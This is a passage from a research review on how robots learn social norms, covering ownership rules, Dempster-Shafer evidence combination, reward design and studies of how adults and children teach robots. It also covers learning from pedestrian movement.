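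The system also keeps a list of permissions for particular objects, so its rules can have exceptions. The robot might be free to move all of Blake's possessions except one favourite pencil. A third record holds the probability that each person owns each object. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule above applies to the wallet with a certainty of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule only if this certainty is above a threshold that the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, it would throw the wallet away.

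Suppose somebody stops a cleaning robot from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues point out that this remark identifies the owner, forbids one action on one mug, and gives a general reason. Their system can adopt a rule after a person states it once. It may narrow the rule to fit the permissions it already has, but it never widens it. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "not while I'm using it", but hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

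If people only say yes or no about particular objects, the system has to infer the rule. After a "no", it starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, such as an owner, a colour or a place, so that the rule still covers the forbidden object but as few permitted ones as possible. If a later "yes" contradicts a rule, the system adds an exception to it.

An objection can also reveal who owns something. The system uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

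P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a cup having an owner, and its only rule about throwing things away is the one above. Before anyone speaks, the probability that throwing the cup away is forbidden is also 0.3. An objection therefore raises the probability of an owner to 1 × 0.3 / 0.3, or certainty. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and the cup has a 0.5 probability of counting as red, the probability of a prohibition before the objection is 0.65. The same objection then raises the probability of an owner only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

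The objection might instead mean that the robot's rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose between these explanations, so they set a cutoff. If the current rules conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people have given, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object. With fewer than ten permissions on record, a single conflict exceeds the cutoff, so a newly installed robot would revise its rules much more readily than an experienced one.

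To test the rule learning, Tan and colleagues simulated 20 coloured blocks. Three simulated people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the rest. The system had to discover rules against throwing away anybody's blocks, picking up the second person's blocks, and collecting red ones. Averaged over 100 runs, its rules predicted this share of the permissions correctly:

| Share of blocks with permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
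|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming that everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. But when information was scarce or uncertain, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones, even though they predicted most permissions. Because the rules are readable, a person can spot the mistake and state the correct rule.

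In another test, the system had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to, and it was corrected after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes per run in each task. Without learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so learning helped much more in the second task.

The evidence from the physical robot is a video of three scenes. In the first, Baxter is clearing a table when a user, Xuan, calls out "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot leaves that object alone, along with the other red objects, which it predicts are also Xuan's. In the second, another user, Jake, tells Baxter to throw away something of Xuan's, and it refuses and apologises. Jake then claims to be the object's only owner, and Baxter throws the object away. In the third, Baxter learns from a few examples not to pick up things that belong to someone.

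The video shows that the parts can work together on a real robot, but not how often they fail. The second scene also shows that anyone willing to lie could have Xuan's belongings thrown away.

### When teachers disagree

A robot could instead record how much evidence supports each side. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) does this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. An ordinary probability of 0.5 that knocking is required could mean that people are evenly split or that the robot has no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by assigning some of the weight to "unknown".

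Each claim then gets a belief, which is the weight of evidence that supports it, and a plausibility, which is the weight of evidence that doesn't contradict it. The two numbers form an interval. A robot that knows nothing about knocking has the interval [0, 1] for the claim that knocking is required. If it has plenty of evidence, evenly split, the interval is close to [0.5, 0.5].

Suppose two nurses tell the medication robot whether to knock at night. The robot gives 0.6 of the first nurse's testimony to "required" and leaves 0.4 as "unknown". It gives 0.5 of the second nurse's testimony to "forbidden" and leaves 0.5 as "unknown". Dempster's rule, the theory's original method of combination, multiplies each part of one testimony by each part of the other:

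| | Second nurse: forbidden (0.5) | Second nurse: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **First nurse: required (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.30 | required, 0.30 |
| **First nurse: unknown (0.4)** | forbidden, 0.20 | unknown, 0.20 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other values by their total, 0.70. This gives about 0.43 for "required" and 0.29 each for "forbidden" and "unknown". The interval is [0.43, 0.71] for "required" and [0.29, 0.57] for "forbidden".

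Knocking has the largest number, 0.43, but neither answer has even half the weight and the intervals overlap, so the robot should ask. The most useful question is when each nurse's answer applies. If the first was thinking of patients who are awake and the second of patients who are asleep, both are right and the robot needs two rules. If there is nobody to ask, it can wait outside with any medication that isn't urgent. The three numbers don't measure how much harm each mistake would do, so the robot has to consider that separately when the medication is urgent.

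The robot should also record the 0.30 that the calculation discarded. If the nurses had been surer, with 0.9 on each side, the result would be 0.47 for each answer and only 0.05 for unknown. The robot would seem well informed, even though the calculation had discarded 81% of the combined weight as contradictory.

Sarathy and colleagues used a later method that moves the old estimate part of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

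new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new evidence

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. The larger p₂ is, the more closely the learner follows the latest evidence. Plausibility changes in the same way.

### Recognising the context

A robot can weigh testimony correctly and still associate it with the wrong place. Sarathy and colleagues showed this with two simulated learners that moved from a library into a boardroom. The evidence came from a study in which 360 people judged which actions were appropriate in pictured places. Among those asked about talking, 42% said it was permitted in the library, and everyone said it was permitted in the boardroom.

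The first learner always had the correct room. Its interval for "talking is permitted in the library" ended at [0.27, 0.64], which includes the true figure of 0.42. The second learner could not reliably tell the rooms apart near the doorway, so it counted evidence from there towards both. Its interval ended at [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower because of the misassigned evidence but excludes the true figure. These were single runs, but they illustrate a general limit of the method. The width of the interval reflects how much evidence the learner has counted, even if some of that evidence belongs to another room.

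In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) applied the same way of representing norms to Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens at Penn State University. Pepper filmed each place and either named the type of room or reported that it was new. It was right about four of the five new types and four of the five familiar ones. The experimenter then typed in the correct label, so recognition errors did not affect what Pepper learned about norms.

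Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do things like talk loudly, listen or walk around. A single answer produced an interval of [0, 0] or [1, 1], or complete certainty. In the first library, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted, and in the second that it was, which widened Pepper's interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

Ayub and Wagner list 24 combinations of room and action, six of them with contradictory answers. Those six needed at least two questions each and the other 18 at least one, which adds up to 30, the most Pepper could ask. Pepper must therefore have used all its questions, and every question it repeated for the same type of room must have received the opposite answer. The experiment shows how Pepper records disagreement, but not whether it can settle on a stable norm. The experimenter was its only teacher and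 took the answers from earlier norm studies. Pepper did not use the norms to choose its actions, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

### Teaching in sentences

Most people would find it easier to teach a robot by talking than by answering a questionnaire. The program in Olson and Forbus (2022), *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, turns English sentences into records that contain a behaviour, a place, how acceptable the behaviour is there, and how common it is. It takes "should" and "must" to mean that a behaviour is obligatory, "can" and "may" that it is optional, and "should not" that it is impermissible. "Often" and "rarely" affect only the record of how common the behaviour is, so the program can store both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without a contradiction.

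Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms, some from etiquette books and some that they wrote themselves, and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The program found a norm in all 100 sentences that expressed one and mistakenly found one in four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had been taught. This is a good test of whether the program interpreted and stored these sentences correctly, but the questions covered the same norms as the training sentences, so it gives little evidence of how well the program would handle the way people talk on a ward.

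The program also accepts norms on very little evidence. It assigns 0.9 of a sentence's weight to the stated norm, leaves 0.1 unassigned, and combines sentences with Dempster's rule. It accepts a norm when the midpoint between belief and plausibility reaches 0.9. A single sentence is enough, because it gives an interval of [0.9, 1]. If two people then contradict the first speaker, the midpoint for their version is about 0.91, and the program accepts that version instead.

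Olson and Forbus describe an agent that hears five pieces of advice about eating on a bus. The driver and a sign say it is allowed, two friends say not to, and a stranger says you should. The agent assigns "optional" and "impermissible" the same interval, [0.47, 0.48]. It gives the driver's advice no more weight than a friend's, although the driver is more likely to know the rules of the bus. More seriously, Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the agent cannot reject a bad norm, such as a racial stereotype, that somebody teaches it. A designer can now give written rules directly to a large pretrained model, but still has to decide whose rules the model should accept.

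### Turning rules into rewards

A robot that has a rule still has to learn how to follow it. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) used norms that people had already stated to generate rewards for reinforcement learning. Their simulated robot, Robby, had to buy a battery. The norms required a buyer to take the right goods and pay at the cash register, in that order. A program checked Robby's history against each norm and gave a reward of 1 when Robby had fulfilled them all.

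This worked in a shop with three items. With 13 items, Robby learned to shop properly in only one of ten runs, because a single reward at the end gave it little guidance along the way. Tomic and colleagues then cut its input from 162 numbers to 39 by leaving out most details of objects the norms did not concern, and nearly all the runs succeeded.

They also tried rewarding Robby as it fulfilled each norm, in a harder version where it had to leave by the door after paying. Adding up these rewards would have let Robby break one norm and still collect points for the others, so they stopped all further rewards after a violation. This helped even without the reduced input, though some of those runs had still not reached good behaviour after four million steps.

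Tomic and colleagues next transferred what Robby had learned to Forky, a simulated factory robot. "Goods" now meant a box on a conveyor belt, and "paying" meant leaving the box at a hatch. Forky succeeded in most attempts without more training, while a robot that started from scratch learned almost nothing. But nobody buys anything in the factory, so Forky acquired a routine for fetching an object and taking it to the right place more than an understanding of payment. The experiments used only simulated robots, which could pick up an item in a single step, and the robots learned to follow norms that the researchers had supplied.

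### Are rewards enough?

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that a robot cannot learn moral norms properly from rewards alone. They criticised inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

Their first objection is that the machine will copy bad behaviour. They imagine a shopper who values a $30 trinket at $60 and loses 100 points if caught stealing it. Buying the trinket is worth 30 points, so stealing has a higher expected value whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. A machine that watched such a shopper would learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues admit this is a problem for learning by observation in general. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people understand norms as influences that everyone in a setting shares, alongside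 their individual desires. Looking for shared influences could help a machine separate a norm from one person's taste, but it wouldn't help if all the shoppers stole.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that copying an action doesn't teach a robot the reason for it. A robot that has learned to stand in line should be able to explain that this is how people take turns, and a person should be able to correct the explanation if it is wrong. An inferred reward function contains no stated reason for a person to correct.

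Their most technical objection concerns norms that depend on the past. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this objection with a simulated care robot. The robot had to give care once a person consented, stop when they withdrew consent, and not resume until they consented again. The person signalled only occasionally, and the robot's description of the current situation did not include the last signal. After training on 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, an inverse reinforcement learning system chose the wrong action on between 30% and 70% of the steps in each of 500 trials.

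One objection is that the robot only needed to remember the last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a designer can't know which parts of the past to store without already knowing the norm, and that a robot that stored everything would never encounter the same situation twice. They concede, however, that a learner could discover for itself what to remember, perhaps with a neural network that has a memory. This weakens the claim considerably, because the experiment then shows only that a reward learner without memory cannot handle consent, not that rewards cannot represent it. The remaining objection to such a network is that people could not easily read or correct what it had learned.

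Explicit rules have the opposite weakness, in that whoever writes them will miss exceptions. Arnold and colleagues accept this and agree that nobody could write down all of morality by hand. They propose a hybrid in which the robot learns norms through language and observation, stores them in logic, and pursues rewards only through the actions that best satisfy those norms. The medication robot would then look for the fastest delivery that includes knocking.

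The hybrid handles exceptions only if the robot can describe them. Tan and colleagues want a robot that throws away an empty drink can but keeps a cherished photograph. Their system can store a prohibition for one photograph, but its conditions include owners, colours and places, and none of these means "cherished", so it would need another correction for the next photograph. A reward function has the same problem if its features don't distinguish cherished photographs from worthless ones. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches usually depend on someone supplying the relevant features. The choice between rules and rewards therefore matters less than either side suggests, although rules have the advantage that a nurse can read them.

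Researchers have continued to combine the two. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hybrid that weights the rewards in reinforcement learning to align an agent with human values. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) consider what happens once a system has its norms. People join and leave a community and their values change, so even norms that once suited everyone need regular revision. On a ward, a written rule would be easy to change, but someone would first have to notice that the staff no longer followed it.

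## How do people teach a robot what is appropriate?

Every method for learning from feedback assumes something about how people teach. TAMER and COACH, for example, assume that praise refers to something the robot did a moment ago. Researchers have checked such assumptions by asking people to teach a robot and recording how they do it. In most of these studies, people taught ordinary skills, such as baking or a card game, because researchers can easily tell whether the robot has learned them correctly. Only one group of researchers asked people to teach norms.

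### Praise for what comes next

An early example is Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal described in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Sophie is a simulated robot that has to learn to bake a cake. It must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The 18 participants could teach Sophie only by using the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and +1, which they could do at any time while it worked. They trained it for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the job Sophie could then do by itself. All but one succeeded.

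Participants could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. Their instructions described every reward as feedback, so a reward for the spoon should have concerned something Sophie had just done with it. But for eight participants, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues argue that such a reward can only have meant "use this next", and many participants said in interviews that they had meant this.

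Sophie's program had no way to handle rewards meant to encourage a future action. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation and credits a reward to the last action. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, all the program's estimates are 0, and the teacher gives the bowl +1 to encourage Sophie to pick it up. At the researchers' learning rate of 0.3, the value of turning rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. TAMER and COACH would make a similar error. If a nurse says "good" as the medication robot reaches a patient's door, hoping that it is about to knock, her praise reinforces arriving at the door instead of knocking.

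The program also ignored which object a reward was about. Participants gradually noticed, and many who had aimed rewards at particular objects at the start stopped doing so.

### Why so much praise?

On average, 69.8% of the rewards participants gave were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its improvement can't fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage Sophie, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

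Encouragement causes trouble for a program that treats every reward as a judgement. If the medication robot enters without knocking and a nurse says "nice try" to be kind, COACH makes the robot more likely to enter without knocking again.

Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as training went on, partly because of earlier work with Cobot, whose users mostly lost interest. But Sophie's teachers averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Some participants said they gave more rewards once they realised that their feedback was helping. However, Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from later ones. The setting probably explains much of the difference from Cobot, since Sophie's teachers were playing a short game for money, while Cobot's users were chatting with friends over several months. Nurses with a robot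 on their ward would be more like Cobot's users.

In response, Thomaz and colleagues designed a second version of Sophie with two changes to how it chose actions:

- **Guidance:** The teacher can use the right mouse button to point to an object before Sophie acts, and the program then tries to choose an action that involves that object.
- **Undo:** After criticism, Sophie reverses its last action if it can, for instance by putting down what it has just picked up. This shows the teacher that the criticism had an effect.

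The 2006 paper also proposes giving teachers a separate way to send general encouragement, and having Sophie look back and forth between objects when it is undecided so that teachers can see where it needs help. It doesn't test these changes. Undoing an action would be less useful for norms than for baking, since a robot that wakes a patient by entering the room can't reverse that by backing out.

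### Instruct or evaluate?

Sophie's teachers used rewards as instructions because they had no other way to give them. In Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% did both.

People chose a teaching strategy based on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done, and how much evidence they had seen that it was learning. Chi and Malle's conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, adds people's emerging trust in the robot to these factors. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports a similar pattern, in which people chose a method based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

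A sensible teacher would instruct a robot that is just beginning and increasingly evaluate its proposals as it improves, returning to instruction when the task gets harder. While the robot is still guessing, an instruction such as "knock" prevents a series of wrong attempts. Once it is right nine times out of ten, waiting for its proposal takes little of the teacher's time and shows her whether it has understood.

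Hsiung and colleagues tested learning algorithms with simulated teachers that mixed instruction and evaluation in proportions set in advance. A person's mix changes as the robot learns, so perhaps no single proportion represents a human teacher.

The change of method could be useful evidence. If a nurse who has been letting the robot make its own proposals suddenly starts instructing it again, she may have lost confidence in it, even if she never says "bad". Or she may have noticed that the next patient is a harder case. A robot would have to know how hard the task is before it could treat her instructions as criticism, and none of the learning rules described so far include this step.

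### Partial credit

Two people who teach a robot only by evaluating it may still mean different things by the same score. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set (*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*).

Each card in Set has four features: the number, shape, colour and fill of the symbols on it. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set on a board of 12 cards. It pointed to three cards at a time, a sound indicated whether it was right, and the participant then scored the attempt. The robot followed the same script for everyone, apart from the order of the boards. Participants knew the robot would not learn during the session, but that their scores would help it learn later.

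A wrong attempt can be nearly right in two ways. It may include some of the cards that make up the set, or it may satisfy the rule for some of the features. For example, the robot might choose two of the three correct cards but break the rule on three of the four features. A teacher who counts cards would see this as a near miss, while one who counts features would see it as a bad mistake. Georgiou and colleagues described each person's scoring with a formula:

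score = β₀ + β_c × c + β_f × f

Here c is the number of correct cards, f is the number of features that satisfy the rule, and the β values show how the person weighed them. On average, the formula explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, so each person scored fairly consistently, but people weighed c and f differently. For 20 people both c and f had a statistically significant effect, for nine only c did, and for seven only f did.

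The researchers then tested how well a program could learn from each way of scoring. They used each person's formula to score attempts on ten million computer-generated boards, reduced to eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each person's scores. They gave each network 1,000 new boards and checked whether the attempt it rated highest was the correct set. The networks were right 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 100%. With eight cards there are 56 possible attempts, so guessing would be right 1.8% of the time.

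This difference is surprisingly large, because people could score in quite different ways and still agree on the right answer. In Set, three cards are all correct exactly when all four features satisfy the rule, so someone who counts only cards and someone who counts only features will both give the correct set their highest score. They differ only in how they rank mistakes, and this ranking can affect how easily a network learns.

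People who knew more about machine learning, artificial intelligence or Set did not provide significantly better formulas. Only 12 participants said they knew at least a fair amount about machine learning, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Still, its results don't suggest that a hospital could solve the problem by choosing technically minded teachers.

The networks learned from formulas rather than from people's scores, and another kind of network might have learned better from the formulas that gave poor results here. The experiment shows that a reasonable and consistent way of scoring can be hard to learn from, but it doesn't show how much this would matter on a ward.

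The problem is also more complicated with norms because people may be teaching different rules, whereas in Set the researchers know that everyone is teaching the same one. Suppose the medication robot knocks but goes in without waiting for an answer. One nurse gives it 7 because it knocked, and another gives it 2 because the patient had no chance to reply. Researchers couldn't tell from these scores alone if the nurses disagree about whether the robot has to wait, or agree on the rule and differ only in how they give partial credit.

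### What teachers think the robot has learned

A teacher usually has to judge from the robot's behaviour whether it is learning, and she may be wrong. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for describing the mismatch. It has four main levels:

| Level | When the robot's program learns |
|---|---|
| No coupling | Never |
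| Singular | Once, after the teaching has finished |
| Iterative | At intervals, such as after each part of the task |
| Step | Continuously |

A researcher places each robot on the scale twice, first by when its program learns and then by when the teacher can see that it has learned. Sophie would have two different positions, because its program updated its estimates as it acted but the results often became visible only when it failed and started again. Many participants described Sophie as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements, which was a reasonable description of what they saw. Most of them still taught it successfully.

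Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers. In some experiments, the robot learned nothing, but its behaviour convinced people that it was learning. In one, a robot's gaze was enough to make people change what they demonstrated and when. Their extra effort had no effect on the robot's later behaviour.

A misleading impression can also improve teaching. In another experiment, one group taught a robot that moved to a new position between demonstrations, and another group taught one that stayed still. Both robots learned only after the teaching had finished, but people with the moving robot thought it more important to give varied examples, and their robot performed better as a result. Dallas and colleagues recommend that a robot's signals should match what it is actually learning, unless the designer means to mislead the teacher. The moving robot complicates this advice, because its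 behaviour led people to give better examples. A robot could get some of the same benefit honestly by asking for a kind of example it hasn't seen yet.

Dallas and colleagues explain these mismatches with constructivism, a theory of human learning. They argue that teachers expect a learner to change during the lesson, while many robots learn only at set times. This explanation is plausible, but the review can't establish it, because all 20 papers came from one survey's reference list and involved different robots and tasks. None of the systems they reviewed learned continuously in the full sense, so the review also can't show how people would teach one that did.

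A mistake is one of the clearest signs that a robot hasn't learned what its teacher thought it had. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, had people teach a dance to an autonomous humanoid robot and analysed their gestures in response to both correct performances and mistakes. These responses matter if a robot's program is designed to rely on criticism after every error. A teacher who thinks an error was her own fault, for example, might repeat the demonstration more carefully without telling the robot it did anything wrong.

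Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, note that people adapt their teaching as a robot's performance changes, and that most research on this has focused on the algorithm. How teachers behave may matter more as robots come into wider use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect that people will more often supervise robots and correct their mistakes than teach them directly. People who mainly correct mistakes will give a very different mix of feedback from Sophie's teachers, who mostly gave praise.

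### Children as teachers

In *Teachable Robots for Education*, Tarakli (2025) studied children who taught a robot in their own classroom. The children gave the robot the simplest kind of feedback, "correct" or "incorrect". Demonstrations would have required them to know the best way to do a task, and speech recognition works poorly on children's voices in a noisy room.

The study involved 58 children aged 8 and 9 at one primary school in the United Kingdom, and the analysis included 53. Each child taught a small humanoid robot called JD in one of two French quizzes. In the vocabulary quiz, the robot chose French translations for five body parts. In the grammar quiz, it had to use words such as "la" and "les" to classify nouns as feminine, masculine or plural. The children had been given a lesson on the material two days earlier and could open a help panel if they were unsure. JD started each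 session with no knowledge of the answers and learned from the child's ratings using a version of the TAMER algorithm.

The children's ratings were right 89% of the time in vocabulary and 74% in grammar. Children teaching vocabulary went from a median of 12.6 seconds per round in the first five rounds to 9.3 seconds in the last five, and they used the help panel less. Children teaching grammar did not get faster or use the help panel less.

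Tarakli concludes that children can successfully guide a robot's learning. Her evidence is mainly the accuracy of their ratings, rather than how much JD knew by the end. A session had only 15 rounds, so each word in the vocabulary quiz received an average of three ratings, and each item in the grammar quiz received 2.5. With so few ratings, one mistake can matter a great deal.

For example, suppose JD's estimate for every answer starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new rating. JD chooses the right answer and the child rates it +1, so the estimate rises to 0.5. The next time, the child mistakenly rates the same answer −1, and the estimate falls to −0.25. JD then switches to a wrong answer, because the answers it hasn't tried are still at 0. At 74% accuracy, about one rating in four is a mistake.

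Over a longer session, random mistakes would tend to cancel out, but a child with a misunderstanding, such as believing that "le" is feminine, could keep giving JD the same wrong rating. JD and the child went over the correct answer after an error, which may have reduced this problem.

Teaching the robot also helped some of the children. Two weeks later, those who had taught it vocabulary scored an average of 0.90 points higher than on their first test, while those who had practised alone on a tablet scored 1.70 points lower. There was no significant difference in grammar.

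Children's accuracy would be harder to measure if they were teaching a robot norms instead of French grammar. French grammar has established rules, so a researcher can count a child's mistakes. If a child tells a robot that it's fine to interrupt a game, a researcher could only compare this with what other people in the community think. If they disagree, the child might have misunderstood an adult rule, or might know playground rules better than the researcher does.

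### What can a learning algorithm assume?

Designers of a learning algorithm can reasonably assume that most teachers want the robot to succeed and will adjust their teaching to help it. They can also expect each teacher to be somewhat consistent within a session, as in the card game. But the robot in that game was following a script, and MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog suggests that people change their standards depending on the learner's past behavior. An algorithm that learns how a particular nurse gives scores should therefore keep checking whether her scoring has changed.

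A robot that learns from a teacher's ratings should not assume that 0 is their midpoint. It could instead subtract her average rating from each score. If her average is +0.4, a rating of +0.2 then counts as −0.2, or mild criticism. This works if she praises everything out of kindness, but it penalises acceptable behaviour if her average is high because the robot is behaving well. It may be better to measure her bias at the start of training, when the robot has not yet done much to deserve praise.

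The algorithm also needs a way to tell whether a remark is about the past or the future. A second button might be enough in a game, but in speech people can refer to both in one sentence, such as "Good, now knock." Tarakli's thesis also proposes a system called ECLAIR, which uses a large language model to interpret the varied remarks people make while teaching. Such a system could apply "good" to the robot's approach and "knock" to its next action, whereas Sophie's program received only a number.

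People probably still point ahead and favor praise when they teach norms instead of skills, since these habits concern how people use feedback rather than what they teach. It is riskier to assume that norms, like skills, have a correct answer behind people's ratings. When two people disagree about a French noun, an algorithm can treat the disagreement as error because at least one of them is wrong. But two nurses may disagree about whether to knock because they hold different norms, and an algorithm that averages their ratings may produce a robot that follows neither.

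## What can a robot learn from people who are not trying to teach it?

Most people on a hospital ward will never deliberately teach a robot. They will walk round it, frown or laugh at it, or perhaps stop to talk to it. A robot could collect far more of these reactions than deliberate ratings, without taking up any of the staff's time. But because nobody intends them as lessons, the robot has to work out what, if anything, they show about the ward's norms.

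### Inferring costs from the way people walk

A nurse walking through a lobby could brush past a visitor or leave a metre between them, and she could cut between two people talking or go round them. Her choices are evidence of what she is trying to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such choices to infer a reward function, a scoring rule that would explain them. Arnold and colleagues criticised the method as a way to teach robots morality. Researchers have also used it for the narrower task of socially aware navigation, which means getting robots to move among people in ways those people find acceptable. One reason for its appeal, according to *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024), is that a designer who writes the reward function by hand has to make unproven assumptions about what counts as social.

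In a common version of the method, the designer lists features of a path, f, such as its length, how close it comes to other people and whether it cuts through a group. Each feature has a cost in a second list, w, which the program has to learn. The program assumes that people usually take cheap paths but sometimes take expensive ones:

P(path) ∝ exp(−w · f)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and each extra unit of cost divides a path's chances by about 2.7. The program then compares the paths that people really took with the paths its current costs predict:

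w ← w + α × (average predicted f − average observed f)

If people cut through groups less often than the program predicts, this step raises the penalty for cutting through. If they walk further than it predicts, the step lowers the penalty for distance. Learning stops when the predicted averages match the observed ones.

Suppose it takes 10 metres to cross the lobby by cutting between the two talkers and 12 metres to go round them, and nine people in ten go round. If each metre carries a penalty of 1, these choices are explained by a penalty of about 4.2 for cutting through the group, the same as for walking an extra 4.2 metres. If each metre carries a penalty of only 0.5, a group penalty of 3.2 explains the same choices equally well. The program can distinguish the two explanations only from data on people who face detours of other lengths. If going round added five metres, the first pair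 of penalties would predict that 31% of people go round, and the second would predict 67%.

*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) is an early study that applied this kind of learning to pedestrians. The researchers' program outperformed the social forces method, a popular model in which forces pull pedestrians towards their goals and push them away from each other. The researchers also used the program to steer a real robot. Good predictions help a robot keep out of people's way, but they don't show that people found the robot's own movements acceptable.

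Averaging several acceptable paths can produce an unacceptable one. If half of all pedestrians pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore modelled the choice of side separately from the natural variation in how people walk. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and trained it on a large public collection of pedestrian trajectories from an uncontrolled setting. Such a network could learn that a half-metre gap is unusual in an empty lobby and normal in a packed one, whereas a weighted sum can do so only if the designer includes crowding as a feature. The disadvantage is that nobody can inspect the network and find, for example, that a group counts as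 much as 4.2 metres of distance.

Some designers still prefer to set the rewards and penalties themselves. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), the robot earns a reward for yielding when a pedestrian crosses its path. It earns nothing for speed while the pedestrian is in the way, so hurrying can't make up for failing to stop. The designers chose the size of each reward through trial runs. The penalty for a collision depends on fault, and is highest when the pedestrian was visible ahead and the robot should have stopped but kept going. A program would have trouble learning to judge fault from recordings of pedestrians, because they rarely walk into each other.

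People may also want a robot to move differently from a person. *Look Further* (2026) describes a Wizard of Oz pilot study in which a robot passed ten people in a straight corridor. They generally gave the lowest ratings to a robot that stopped at a set distance from them. When the robot kept to one side at a constant speed, some people felt anxious because they couldn't tell whether it might suddenly change position. When it started in the middle, they felt less safe if it moved aside abruptly two or four metres away. A person walking steadily along the wall probably wouldn't worry anyone, because others can see where she is looking. The study is too small to settle how a robot should pass people, but it gives a reason to test a robot that has learned from pedestrians by running it around people, as well as checking how closely its paths match human ones.

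### When common behaviour is not a norm

A learned penalty of 4.2 metres is ambiguous in the same way as Malle, Bello and Scheutz's example of ice cream on the beach. People may walk round the two talkers because walking between them is rude, because the gap is narrow, or because they don't want to get drawn into the conversation. All three motives produce the same paths, so the program represents them with the same number. A record of where people walked also can't show whether they demand this behaviour of each other.

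The method can miss norms as well as infer ones that don't exist. If most visitors walk past the hand gel at the entrance to a ward, a program that learns from their paths will assign no value to stopping there, even though the ward's rules require it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, directly compared imitation with explicit principles, though in a keyboard game rather than on a robot. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each tried to cross an intersection first. Both started with 50 points and lost points every time they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. A collision reset both scores to zero, then deducted 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

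Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 rounds played by 96 people and looked for what distinguished good rounds from bad ones. In good rounds, the likely outcome became clear early, one player gave way while the other went ahead, and the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for large language models. Because these models respond too slowly to play live, they trained small, fast programs to copy one model's decisions. They trained other programs to imitate the human players directly.

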